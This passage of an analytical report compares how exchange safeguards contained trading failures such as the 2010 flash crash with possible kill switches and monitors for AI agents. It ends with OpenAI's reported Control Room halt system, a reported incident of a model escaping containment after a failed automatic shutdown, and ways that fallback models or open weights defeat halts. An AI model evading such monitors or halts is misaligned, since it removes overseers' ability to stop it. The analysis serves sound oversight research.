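# Exchange-centred markets and open AI agent ecosystems: which safeguards contained trading failures, and whether agents have equivalents

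## How a trade and an AI agent's action each reach the world

Computer programs have traded with one another on stock exchanges for decades, and some have failed badly. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell by about 9% and recovered almost entirely within 36 minutes (Chiodo and Müller, *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, 2025). People sometimes cite such episodes when they discuss AI agents, programs built on an AI model that pursue a goal by taking actions, not only by producing text for a person. If trading programs could fail at machine speed and do so little lasting damage, perhaps agents can too.

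The strength of the comparison depends on the environment the programs act in. An exchange is a venue whose operator receives all orders for it, matches them by published rules and can halt trading. Many AI agents are moving into open agent ecosystems, where agents with different owners act on each other and on outside services, and no single operator handles every action. In either setting, containing a failure means four separate tasks: stopping it, limiting its size, tracing its cause and undoing its effects. A system can do well at one and badly at another; for example, it may keep a complete record of a failure but have no way to stop it.

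### The path of an order

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of one instrument, such as a company's shares, usually with a price limit. Suppose a fund's program is meant to sell 500 shares at $40 or better, but a bug makes it submit an order to sell 500,000, increasing the order's value from $20,000 to $20 million.

The fund's orders reach the exchange through a broker, whose computers first run a pre-trade check, an automatic test of each order against size, price and credit limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share markets in the United States, requires these checks. Under its *Rule 15c3-5*, brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that appear to be erroneous. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so the fund cannot loosen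 them. The broker's surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of executed trades, and its chief executive must certify the system every year. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010 to end "naked" access, in which customers' orders reached an exchange unfiltered. This was six months after the flash crash, so the requirement played no part in containing it, though some brokers may have already run similar checks by choice.

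The order then reaches the exchange's gateway, the system that takes in brokers' orders. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) lets a firm set its own limits there on the size or dollar value of a single order and on its total credit exposure. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023) describes tests the exchange added that year for duplicate orders and for orders that are large relative to a share's normal daily volume. For most of these single-order limits, the gateway rejects any order that breaks them. For broader breaches, the firm chooses in advance from the responses listed in another SEC notice on the same rule: a warning, a block on new orders, or cancellation of orders until the exchange reinstates the firm. The firm can also use a kill switch, which stops one participant's activity and cancels its pending actions. Its clearing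 firm, which handles its trades after execution, can view the limits and set some of them if the trading firm agrees.

Setting these limits is optional, but every order passes through the checks. NYSE chose this design because Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had warned that if the checks slowed only the firms that opted in, every firm would have an incentive to avoid them. NYSE expected all the checks together to add well under a microsecond of delay. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026), the exchange describes the checks as a supplement to brokers' own systems and leaves legal responsibility with the brokers.

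If the 500,000-share order gets through all this, it enters the order book, an electronic list of bids and offers. When a bid and an offer match, the exchange executes the trade, according to the trading firm Optiver's *How today's stock markets work*. The exchange operator has its widest powers at this stage. It can pause trading through a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses or slows activity when a measured quantity, typically a price move, crosses a threshold. It can also cancel completed trades that its rules class as clearly erroneous. It has a record of every order it received, but the SEC did not order the exchanges to plan a record covering all venues, the Consolidated Audit Trail, until July 2012. Twenty-nine exchanges and associations govern the trail today, and in November 2026 the SEC proposed to take it over, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of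 Trade Data* (2026).

The trade then goes to a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller after a trade and collects collateral, called margin, from both to cover possible losses. For US shares, this is the National Securities Clearing Corporation. *The Lifecycle of a Trade*, published by its parent company, DTCC, describes how the clearing house confirms the details with both firms and then takes on the duty to complete the trade if either cannot pay. An affiliate later moves the shares. The guarantee protects whoever bought the 500,000 shares, but not the fund that never meant to sell them. By this stage, a mistaken trade will normally go through unless the exchange voids it.

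### The path of an agent's task

A tenant might ask an AI assistant to get the boiler repaired this week for no more than $300 and to pay the bill.

The instruction goes to a model, usually on its provider's servers. The provider can refuse the request, log it or suspend the account, and the tenant can end the session. But nobody at this stage has a quantity or price field to check. The $300 limit is only text in the instruction, so it holds only as far as the model follows it, unless a later program enforces it.

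The model acts through tool calls, which are requests to an outside program or service, such as to send an email or run code. Software from the company that built the agent carries out these requests, and this step is the closest equivalent to a broker's pre-trade check. The company can withhold some tools, hold a payment until the tenant approves it, log every call and shut the agent off. It largely decides for itself how strictly to apply these controls, whereas a broker must comply with Rule 15c3-5.

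The task then spreads over several channels, the routes by which agents affect the world or each other, such as email, code repositories, payments and physical services. The agent looks up heating engineers, writes to a few of them and puts a visit in the tenant's calendar. The mail provider can block a message and the calendar provider can reject an entry, and each logs its own part. Neither can halt the whole repair job, because neither has any sign that it exists. Finality, the point after which the system that carried out an action cannot reverse it, also comes at a different time in each channel. An email usually cannot be recalled once it arrives, but the tenant can delete a calendar entry days later.

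One repair firm replies through its own agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar scene in *Virtual Agent Economies*, where two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation and bargain for it through a third agent. They see new connection standards as a sign that such dealings will become common: Agent2Agent (A2A), for messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for links between models and tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents often exchange free-form messages instead of using rigid interfaces. A gateway then has no field to compare with a ceiling, even if the connection itself is standard. The tenant can stop the assistant but not the repair firm's agent, which may already have ordered a part from a supplier or moved another customer's appointment.

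Of an agent's actions, payment looks most like a trade on an exchange. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) launched with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. It uses cryptographically signed records of what the user approved, called mandates. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has one mandate for the purchase and a linked one for the payment, each with a receipt that can serve as evidence in a dispute. According to a guide by the vendor Eco, the provider of the payment credential verifies the payment mandate, as does the payment network where there is one, and the merchant then verifies that the purchase matches the one it created. Any of them can refuse. A tenant who will be away can sign limits beforehand, such as permitted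 merchants and acceptable items. A program can then test part of the original instruction, but neither the limits nor the other checks test whether the boiler needed the repair.

Then an engineer arrives and replaces a pump. If it was the wrong pump, a refund returns the money, but somebody still has to come back and do the job properly.

The faulty share order specified an instrument, a quantity and a price, and it kept that form until it was executed. Everyone who handled it could therefore check the quantity and price against a numerical limit. The repair job began as a sentence, then became a tool call, an email, a signed payment and finally a visit, and each organisation involved saw only part of it.

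### Two ends of a scale

The US share market is less centralised than the path of a single order suggests. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) counts 17 operating exchanges that trade US-listed shares and three more with approval to start. In 2005 there were eight, plus Nasdaq, which did not formally become an exchange until the next year. Private links connect these exchanges to trading systems run by brokers and dealers, and since the end of 2024 trading away from the exchanges has regularly exceeded half of total volume. This structure is partly deliberate. When the SEC drew up the present framework in 2005, it said it wanted to avoid both isolated markets and "a totally centralized system". The share market is therefore run by a group of operators under common rules, and a halt on one venue stops trading in a share across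 the market only if the other venues stop as well.

Agents are less scattered than the boiler job might suggest. Many run on the platforms of a few companies, any of which can cut off an account or an agent, and a card network can decline a payment whichever agent requested it. This concentration creates points at which agents could be stopped, but also a shared weakness. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that if a handful of models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents, those agents may all react to the same signal in the same way.

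### Four features and four tasks

Four features of the trading path stand out as possible reasons why failures there stayed contained.

A central operator is a body that all actions on a venue pass through and that can refuse, halt or void them. An audit trail is a time-stamped record that ties each action to a responsible party. The action space is the set of things a participant can do. It is narrow on an exchange, where participants can do little except send, change and cancel orders. Capital requirements make participants put up money as margin at the clearing house or stay within the credit limits in the broker's check before they act.

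Each feature probably helps with some tasks more than others. The entries below are hypotheses, and the record may contradict any of them.

| Feature | Stopping the failure | Limiting its size | Tracing its cause | Undoing its effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central operator | Strong: one decision halts a whole venue | Strong: can reject extreme orders | Moderate: sees its own venue only | Strong: can void completed trades |
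| Audit trail | Weak, unless staff watch it live | Weak, apart from deterrence | Strong: links each action to a party | Moderate: shows which trades to void |
| Narrow action space | Moderate: a halt has only one kind of action to cover | Strong: size is a number that a program can test in advance | Moderate: all records share one format | Strong: a trade has an exact reverse |
| Capital requirements | Moderate: a firm without credit cannot keep trading | Strong: puts a ceiling on exposure | Weak, though posting collateral requires a known party | Moderate: collateral pays counterparties but does not restore prices |

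Evidence counts against an entry if the task went well without the feature or badly with it. There is already such evidence against the audit-trail row, since US investigators had no consolidated trail in 2010 and still published an explanation of the flash crash that year. Exchanges also tend to have all four features at once, so a single well-contained crash cannot show which of them were responsible.

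### Reassurance and doubt

The case for reassurance starts with financial markets, probably the best-documented trial of rival programs acting on each other faster than people can follow. Their famous failures were short. The 2010 fall reversed within the hour. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes because faulty software kept repeating orders that it had already completed. Chiodo and Müller report that this wiped out three-quarters of the company's equity value and led to its sale later that year, but the loss fell mainly on Knight, the firm that made the mistake. Regulators also had time to learn between failures, and Rule 15c3-5 is one result. The argument is strong because the damage stayed limited even though the programs were competitors looking for profit in each other's moves, and nobody had to make them benevolent.

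The same point shows the argument's weakness. If good behaviour by the programs did not contain the failures, then either something around them or luck did. The lesson applies to agents only if they have something comparable around them. Even a compulsory check does not necessarily work, since Rule 15c3-5 already applied to brokers when Knight's failure occurred in August 2012.

Those who doubt the comparison mostly point to structural differences. Chiodo and Müller note that no comprehensive register of deployed AI systems exists, so developers often cannot know what other systems will operate alongside their own, and human monitors may react too slowly or miss the problem. Tomašev and colleagues add that possibly no one can see the overall state of a system of interacting agents. They describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents deal with one another, more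 or less separated from the human economy. They warn that if this separation is weak and nobody designed it, a flash crash could spread to the human economy and do widespread financial harm. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system, and that records of their interactions may not reveal this, which would weaken even a complete audit trail.

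These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't show that disasters have happened. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe their own approach as anticipatory, aimed at threats not yet widely observed. The doubters also accept some lessons from markets. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses between interacting AI systems and cite the trading halt of 2010 as a model.

One small failure took place without an exchange around it in 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs on the same title. One program set its price at 0.9963 times the rival's, the other at 1.270589 times. Together these raised the price by about 27% a day, and within weeks a biology book cost more than $23 million. Chiodo and Müller tell the story as a warning. It clearly shows propagation without compromise, meaning harm that spreads through agents working as intended, because they act on a bad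 signal that others produced. Yet the failure stayed trivial, even though there was no operator to halt it and no capital at stake. The programs could only change a listed price, and they did so once a day, which left one of the sellers time to notice.

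## What contained the flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash had two phases that ended differently. Stock-index futures fell first and began to rise around when their exchange paused trading for five seconds. Hundreds of individual shares and funds kept falling after that, with no market-wide halt, until buyers returned. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme share trades and let the others stand.

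Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published the main official account of the crash on 30 September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the staff report's chronology at length and adds a study of the accounts that traded futures that day.

### A seller with no price limit

Share prices were already falling before the crash on 6 May amid worry about Greek government debt. By 2 pm New York time the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, had lost 1.5% since the morning, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commonly quoted 9% fall is measured from the previous day's close, so it includes this slower decline. Although the crash reversed, the Dow still finished the day 3.2% down.

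At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, a broad index of US shares. The company used a program that set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

Under this rule the program sold faster whenever other people traded more. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), by CME Group, which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, reports that about 74,000 contracts changed hands in the five minutes from 2:30 and about 248,000 in the five minutes from 2:40. A 9% share would therefore have grown from roughly 6,600 contracts to 22,300. Heavy trading often means that a market can absorb a large seller, but in a panic it can mean that the market cannot.

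The early buyers included fast-trading firms, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets. The arbitrageurs bought the falling futures and sold index funds or individual shares, which spread the selling to the share market.

The futures exchange already ran automatic checks on incoming orders. It capped a single E-mini order at 2,000 contracts and rejected offers to sell at more than 12 index points below the last price. Both checks are suited to catching typing errors, but the regulators' staff found no evidence of one on 6 May. A program can pass both checks by sending many modest orders near the current price. No safeguard had stopped the fall by 2:45:28 pm, when the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

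### Sixteen fast accounts

Many people blamed the crash on high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this claim with the exchange's records of every regular trade in the main E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May. The records included the buyer's and seller's account numbers, which investigators did not have for shares, and showed whose order had been waiting in the order book.

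Trading on 6 May involved 15,422 accounts. To identify the professional middlemen, the researchers looked for accounts that had traded actively on the previous three days without holding large positions. An account's average position at the end of the day, for example, could not exceed 5% of its trading volume. This left 195 accounts. The study classed the 16 busiest, which were far more active than the rest, as high-frequency traders and the other 179 as market makers.

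This sorting used only the earlier days, so the 16 accounts could have behaved differently on 6 May, but mostly they did not. Their combined position stayed near zero and rarely passed 4,000 contracts, about $200 million, as on the calmer days. The researchers also modelled how these holdings changed from second to second in response to recent prices and existing positions. Nearly all the estimates for the 13-minute fall showed no significant change from the accounts' usual behaviour. The researchers concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash. These traders were also never going to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts, since they rarely held more than 4,000 between them.

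They did make the fall worse. After buying about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes, some of them began selling their holdings aggressively, often to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 pm, the 16 accounts traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while their combined position changed by only 200. The researchers call this a "hot potato" effect. This trading absorbed almost none of the selling, but it added to the volume that the mutual fund's program used to set its pace. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, so another 27,000 contracts would have raised its target for the next minute by about 2,400.

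The study also describes a trading practice that is common on ordinary days but harmful in a crash. Suppose buyers at a price of 1,000.00 want only 100 more contracts. A fast trader sells them those 100 and immediately offers to buy at 999.75, the next price down. If the price keeps falling, the trader buys the contracts back at 999.75 and makes $1,250. On 3–5 May the 16 accounts made 34% of all sales that executed immediately against a waiting buy order, but 55% of those that used up the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step. On 6 May their share of those final sales fell to 39% as other traders took a larger share, but the price dropped a step about three times as often as on a normal day.

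The study covers only one futures contract, so it provides little evidence about what fast traders did in individual shares, where the worst prices occurred.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 pm the exchange's "stop logic" paused trading in the E-mini. Stop logic exists because many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are orders to sell once the price drops to a set level. In a fast fall, one batch of these sales can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Stop logic pauses the market if the waiting stop orders would move the price outside a set range (6 index points either way for the E-mini, or about 0.6% at the time). During a pause, traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, but none execute.

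The E-mini traded only on this exchange's platform, so one pause halted all trading in it. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Of the four features of the trading path, only the central operator visibly intervened to stop the fall in futures.

Whether the pause caused prices to turn is less clear. CME Group wrote four days later that the day's low came "precisely" when the pause began, and argued that the pause had worked well by drawing in buyers, but the company was judging its own safeguard. The stop logic also acts only when prices are falling steeply, and by then they may be low enough to attract buyers anyway. A low close to the pause would therefore not be surprising even if the pause had no effect.

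The account records help a little here. Kirilenko and colleagues classify accounts that ended the day with a clear net sale or purchase as "fundamental" sellers or buyers. The rates per minute below are calculated from their totals.

| | Fall (about 13 minutes) | Recovery (about 23 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales by fundamental sellers | 83,599 contracts, about 6,200 a minute | 110,177 contracts, about 4,900 a minute |
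| Net purchases by fundamental buyers | 49,665 contracts, about 3,700 a minute | 110,369 contracts, about 4,900 a minute |

Selling slowed by about a fifth after the pause but was still very heavy. The mutual fund's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 pm, sold the other 40,000 by around 2:51, while prices were rising. Buying changed more, rising by about a third. During the fall, traders with no settled direction had bought most of the contracts that the fundamental buyers did not. In the recovery, the fundamental buyers matched the sellers almost exactly.

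Lower prices may have brought these buyers in, or the pause may have given them time to place orders, or both. The pause probably held back a batch of stop-loss sales when there were almost no buyers, and that alone could have prevented a deeper fall, but nobody can test what would have happened without it. Kirilenko and colleagues favour wider use of short pauses followed by an orderly reopening. The theory is reasonable, because traders who must wait cannot race each other to sell, but one well-timed pause is weak evidence for it.

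There is less evidence that capital requirements helped contain the crash. According to CME Group, every futures trade from the period had cleared and settled by 10 May, which is consistent with collateral protecting the other side of each trade. However, the company credits its price controls, not margin, with keeping trading orderly. Middlemen limited their own losses by being unwilling to hold large positions, but this also led them to sell contracts straight back into a falling market, so a limit that protects each trader can leave the market as a whole with too few buyers.

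### Shares and funds keep falling

All 30 shares in the Dow reached their lows after the futures pause began. The last was Kraft Foods, at 2:47:59 pm. The delay did not matter much for most shares. CFTC and SEC staff found that about 86% of US-listed securities had lows less than 10% below their 2:40 pm price. The rest fell further, including the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, which dropped 36% from its 2:40 price, and the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at one cent.

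A price of one cent was possible because of "stub quotes". Market makers in shares had to offer both a buying and a selling price at all times, and some met this duty by quoting prices so extreme that they never expected to trade at them. A stop-loss order often becomes an order to sell at any price once it takes effect. Once other buyers had withdrawn, such an order could be filled at the stub price. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets but trade like a share, made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more.

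The share market had a general circuit breaker, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow, and the Dow fell about 9%. The New York Stock Exchange could also slow trading in a single share while more orders arrived, but only on its own venue, and orders could go elsewhere. It slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 pm, and the share price reached its low 83 seconds later. It slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10 pm, and Accenture shares traded at one cent within two minutes.

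The regulators' staff recorded opposing views of this mechanism. Some people thought it removed buyers from the market by sending sell orders to venues that had even fewer. Others thought it gathered buy orders in New York, which then absorbed some of the selling. Shortly before 2:40 pm, two exchanges also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main listing venue for ETFs, under a rule for venues that repeatedly respond too slowly. This sensibly protected each exchange but may have cut ETF sellers off from willing buyers. Operators had strong powers on their own venues but little power across venues, and the staff expected exchanges to propose pauses for individual shares.

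Buyers, not an operator, ended this phase, and by 3:08 pm most securities were back at ordinary prices. Procter & Gamble shares had fallen to a low of $39.37 from around $62 a few minutes earlier. Anyone who trusted the earlier price and had money to spend could expect a quick profit from buying, and each purchase helped push the price back up.

Returning buyers helped prices recover, but they are not one of the four features of the trading path. They needed a working exchange and enough capital, and they bought for their own profit without being told to. Shares recovered without a market-wide pause, which weakens the case that futures needed one to recover. It does not settle the question, because the rise in futures may have led share buyers to believe that the worst was over.

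### The dispute over the cause

In their September report, the staff treat the mutual fund's sale as the trigger, in a market that was already nervous and short of buyers. The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year, but its size alone does not fully explain the crash. The staff had noted in May that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. The selling program's disregard for price seems at least as important as the number of contracts.

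Nanex, a market-data firm, saw the sale of E-minis as one cause among several. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), it blamed a flood of price quotations and delays in the New York Stock Exchange's quotation system, combined with the sale and the news from Greece. CME Group saw no sign that trading algorithms in its futures had caused the crash, and suspected the conflicting rules of the share-trading venues. Those rules could explain why Procter & Gamble kept falling after futures had begun to recover. They do less to explain why futures fell, and CME Group itself describes futures as slightly leading the decline. Others have suggested deliberate manipulation.

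The study of the 16 fast accounts is the most detailed evidence, but it does not independently confirm the official account. The staff based their explanation of the trigger partly on an early version of the study, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The trading data are confidential, and Kirilenko and colleagues say that other researchers are unlikely ever to validate the results.

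Whichever of these accounts is right, the pause, the returning buyers and the cancellations happened as described. The dispute matters more for stopping a failure at its source. If the staff are right, nobody stopped the program that set off the crash, and it ran until it had nothing left to sell.

### Cancelled trades and the losses that stood

Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. Many came from ordinary investors' orders. Some were purchases at more than 90% above the 2:40 price. CFTC and SEC staff counted 1,205 of these in a preliminary tally, for a total of $457 million, or about $1,700 a share.

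By voiding trades, the operators returned shares or money to particular people, which neither the pause nor the buyers could do. This came too late to limit the fall. It also applied only to shares, since CME Group reported no cancelled or disputed trades in its stock-index futures.

The 60% cutoff was harsh on investors whose losses fell just short of it. Suppose two investors each held a share worth $50 at 2:40 pm, and stop-loss orders sold one share for $19.50, a fall of 61%, and the other for $20.50, a fall of 59%. Only the first investor would have got the share back.

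The staff's preliminary figures give the number of sales on each side. The shortfall, estimated from their totals, is how much less sellers received than the same shares were worth at 2:40 prices.

| Sale price compared with 2:40 pm | Trades | Sellers received | Estimated shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% lower | 63,890 | $522 million | $58–131 million | Stood |
| 20–30% lower | 12,923 | $85 million | $21–37 million | Stood |
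| 30–40% lower | 6,112 | $30 million | $13–20 million | Stood |
| 40–50% lower | 2,519 | $10 million | $6–10 million | Stood |
| 50–60% lower | 1,682 | $8 million | $8–13 million | Stood |
| 60% or more lower | 14,473 | $8 million | At least $21 million | Cancelled |

The last row is smaller than the final figure of 20,000 partly because it leaves out purchases at inflated prices and trades with unreliable time stamps.

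The sellers just inside the line, in 1,682 trades, gave up roughly $8 million to $13 million. Sellers in all trades between 10% and 60% below the earlier price gave up between $107 million and $210 million. Sellers may have given up the most in trades at nearly normal prices. Investors sold $37.4 billion of shares at prices up to 10% lower, and if they received only 1% less on average, they gave up about $380 million.

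Whoever bought those shares gained what the sellers lost. The crash looks harmless in a chart of the index partly because such transfers between investors do not show once prices have recovered. The sellers who lost money included investors who had set stop-loss orders to protect themselves.

Cancelling more trades would also have caused problems. Someone who bought at $19.50 and resold at $45 before the purchase was cancelled could owe a share they no longer had. If exchanges voided every unusually cheap purchase, fewer people would risk buying in the next crash, and buyers ended this one. The staff wanted cancellation procedures to be more consistent and predictable, so that a buyer in a falling market could judge beforehand which purchases would stand.

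## The central operator and its possible counterparts among AI agents

In May 2010, US exchanges had no way to pause trading in one company's shares on every venue at once. The SEC approved such pauses the next month, starting with companies in the S&P 500. In 2013, the price bands used today began to replace them. The exchanges have also lowered the threshold for stopping the whole market, and they now cancel trades in fewer circumstances.

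### The tools that operators have now

The broadest tool is the market-wide halt. Trading in all US-listed shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 pm onwards, because the market closes at 4 pm, but a 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. A fall as large as the 2010 crash would trigger today's rule. The rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, each time at the 7% threshold.

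A separate rule for individual shares, Limit Up-Limit Down, bars trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, and it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. Smaller companies and very cheap shares have wider bands.

Suppose a large company's share has averaged $40, which gives a band from $38 to $42, and a faulty program starts selling with no price limit. Its sales use up the offers to buy at $39.90, then at $39.50, and so on down to $38, where the band stops the price from falling further. Trading continues if buyers take everything on sale at $38 within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it on all venues for at least five minutes, then reopens with an auction that matches as many of the waiting orders as it can at one price. A program that sold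 500,000 shares inside this band would receive at most $1 million less than it would at the average price. At one cent a share, the price Accenture fell to in 2010, it would receive almost $20 million less.

The band follows the price, so it works better against sudden falls than steady ones. A share that lost 1% a minute would stay about 3% below its recent average, inside the band, so it could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a trading pause.

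A kill switch cancels one firm's waiting orders, but the firm's completed trades stand. If it had bought shares and was about to sell futures to hedge them, it now holds the shares unhedged and cannot sell the futures on that exchange until someone restores its access.

Exchanges rely less on cancelling trades than they did in 2010. Under rules they adopted from 2022, a trade inside the price band during normal hours generally stands, because the band has already excluded extreme prices. Exchanges can still cancel trades that a technical fault lets through outside the band. They can also cancel trades made in the early morning or evening, when no bands apply, if the price is too far from a reference price. A firm normally has 30 minutes to request a cancellation. Buyers can now mostly know which purchases will stand, which they could not during the 2010 crash because the exchanges chose the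 60% cutoff afterwards.

### What the operator's power rests on

Part of the operator's power comes from its position. Every order for a venue reaches the operator's computers before it can take effect, so the operator can halt trading without relying on the faulty program to stop or knowing which program is at fault.

Market-wide halts depend on regulation as well as on the exchanges' central position. Much US share trading takes place away from the exchanges, and it stops too because regulators require brokers' and dealers' own systems to observe the same halts and price bands.

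These common rules depend on a shared measure of trouble, such as the price of a share or the level of the S&P 500. Everyone can see these figures within moments, and moving them takes trades with real money. Nobody has to judge during a crash whether the market is in trouble. Firms also accepted the rules when they joined the exchange, so the operator can refuse a firm's orders without negotiating first.

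This is mildly encouraging for agents. Several organisations could together do an operator's job if they agreed on what to measure and how to respond. Without that agreement, even a well-placed company has to rely on its own judgement and its contracts with customers.

### When halts do harm

On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, US markets opened steeply lower. The S&P 500 fell by about 5%, too little for a market-wide halt, but the price bands on individual securities triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, by the SEC staff's count.

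A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than the shares and sell the shares. That morning many of those shares had not opened yet or were paused, so traders could not work out what a fund was worth or protect themselves after buying it, and some stopped bidding. Two of the largest funds both tracked the S&P 500, yet one fell by about 8% at its lowest point and the other by about 26%.

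Some pauses led to more pauses because limits on the reopening auctions kept certain funds from returning to a sensible price in one step. These funds reopened too low, rose quickly and hit the top of the new band. The exchanges have since changed the reopening procedure, but pausing a share still takes away a price that other traders were using, which is a more basic problem.

Traders may also sell earlier because they expect a halt. If the index is down 6% and trading halts at 7%, someone who needs to sell that day may sell at once to avoid having to wait, which pushes the index closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled it in 1994.

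In January 2016, a new rule in China halted stock trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On the rule's fourth day, the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a minute or two. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

The Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, which left little room for prices to move after the first halt, and prices might have fallen anyway. US thresholds are further apart. A working group from the exchanges and the securities industry found no clear sign of a magnet effect in the four US halts of March 2020, but that is a small sample, and the exchanges were judging their own rule. The risk seems to depend heavily on where the thresholds are set.

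An operator that can stop all trading can also stop it by accident. On 28 November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped futures trading for about ten hours at CME Group, the company whose five-second pause had halted the E-mini in 2010. The New York Stock Exchange had an outage of more than three hours in July 2015, but its listed shares continued to trade on other exchanges. E-mini traders had no other venue for the same contract, so both the 2010 pause and the 2025 outage stopped all trading in it.

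### Five candidates among AI agents

No organisation has the exchange operator's role among agents, but several kinds of organisation handle part of what agents do. The speeds below are rough estimates based on how such services normally work.

| Candidate | What it sees | How fast it can stop an agent | Authority | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text going into and out of its model, including requests for tool calls | Seconds to minutes after a decision | Contract with the customer | Other companies' models, open models on private machines, actions already under way |
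| Cloud host | Machines, network traffic and the account that pays | Minutes, once it knows which machine | Contract with the customer, court orders | The meaning of encrypted messages, machines elsewhere |
| Agent marketplace | Publisher, description, installations, sometimes sales | At once for new users, slower for installed copies | Agreement with the publisher | Agents from other sources, dealings outside the marketplace |
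| Software registry | Packages of code that people and agents publish or download | Minutes to hours to withdraw a package | Terms of use | Copies already installed and what they do |
| Payment network | Amount, payer's credential and merchant | Seconds, before a payment is approved | Rules that banks and merchants accept | The purpose of a payment, and everything an agent does without paying |

The model provider is best placed to see what an agent is trying to do, because the agent calls the model at each step of its work. If the provider refuses the next call, the agent cannot plan any further steps.

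OpenAI has built a switch of this kind for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that connects every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the steps. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The delay occurs because permissions are stored temporarily, and OpenAI is working to remove it.

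Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute in 2012. At that rate, a stop after 35 seconds would have limited the loss to about $6 million instead of $460 million. However, the 35 seconds start only when someone or something decides to stop the job. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an automatic shutdown at the company failed after an alert, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

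If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns. This caution makes sense for research, where a lost day mainly wastes time and money. If the same default applied to agents that run deliveries or hospital bookings, a fault in the switch would halt their work, much as the cooling failure at CME Group's data centre halted trading.

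OpenAI owns the models, computers and tasks that Control Room covers, but it has less control over customers' agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and external use as separate stages with their own safeguards, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has other takedown and emergency arrangements for models it serves to the public. Cutting off a customer's agent prevents new steps, but it cannot recall an email or end a program the agent has already started on another company's server. The customer may also have set the agent to switch to a rival's model whenever the first stops responding, which is a sensible precaution against outages but would also defeat the halt.

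A provider can't shut off a model it has released openly, because anyone can download the files and run the model on a private machine, where the provider can neither see nor stop it. Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* that open models may lag the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months, and that people can breach their safeguards. If the lag is that short, a dangerous new ability that a provider can shut off in its own model may appear within a year in agents it can't shut off.

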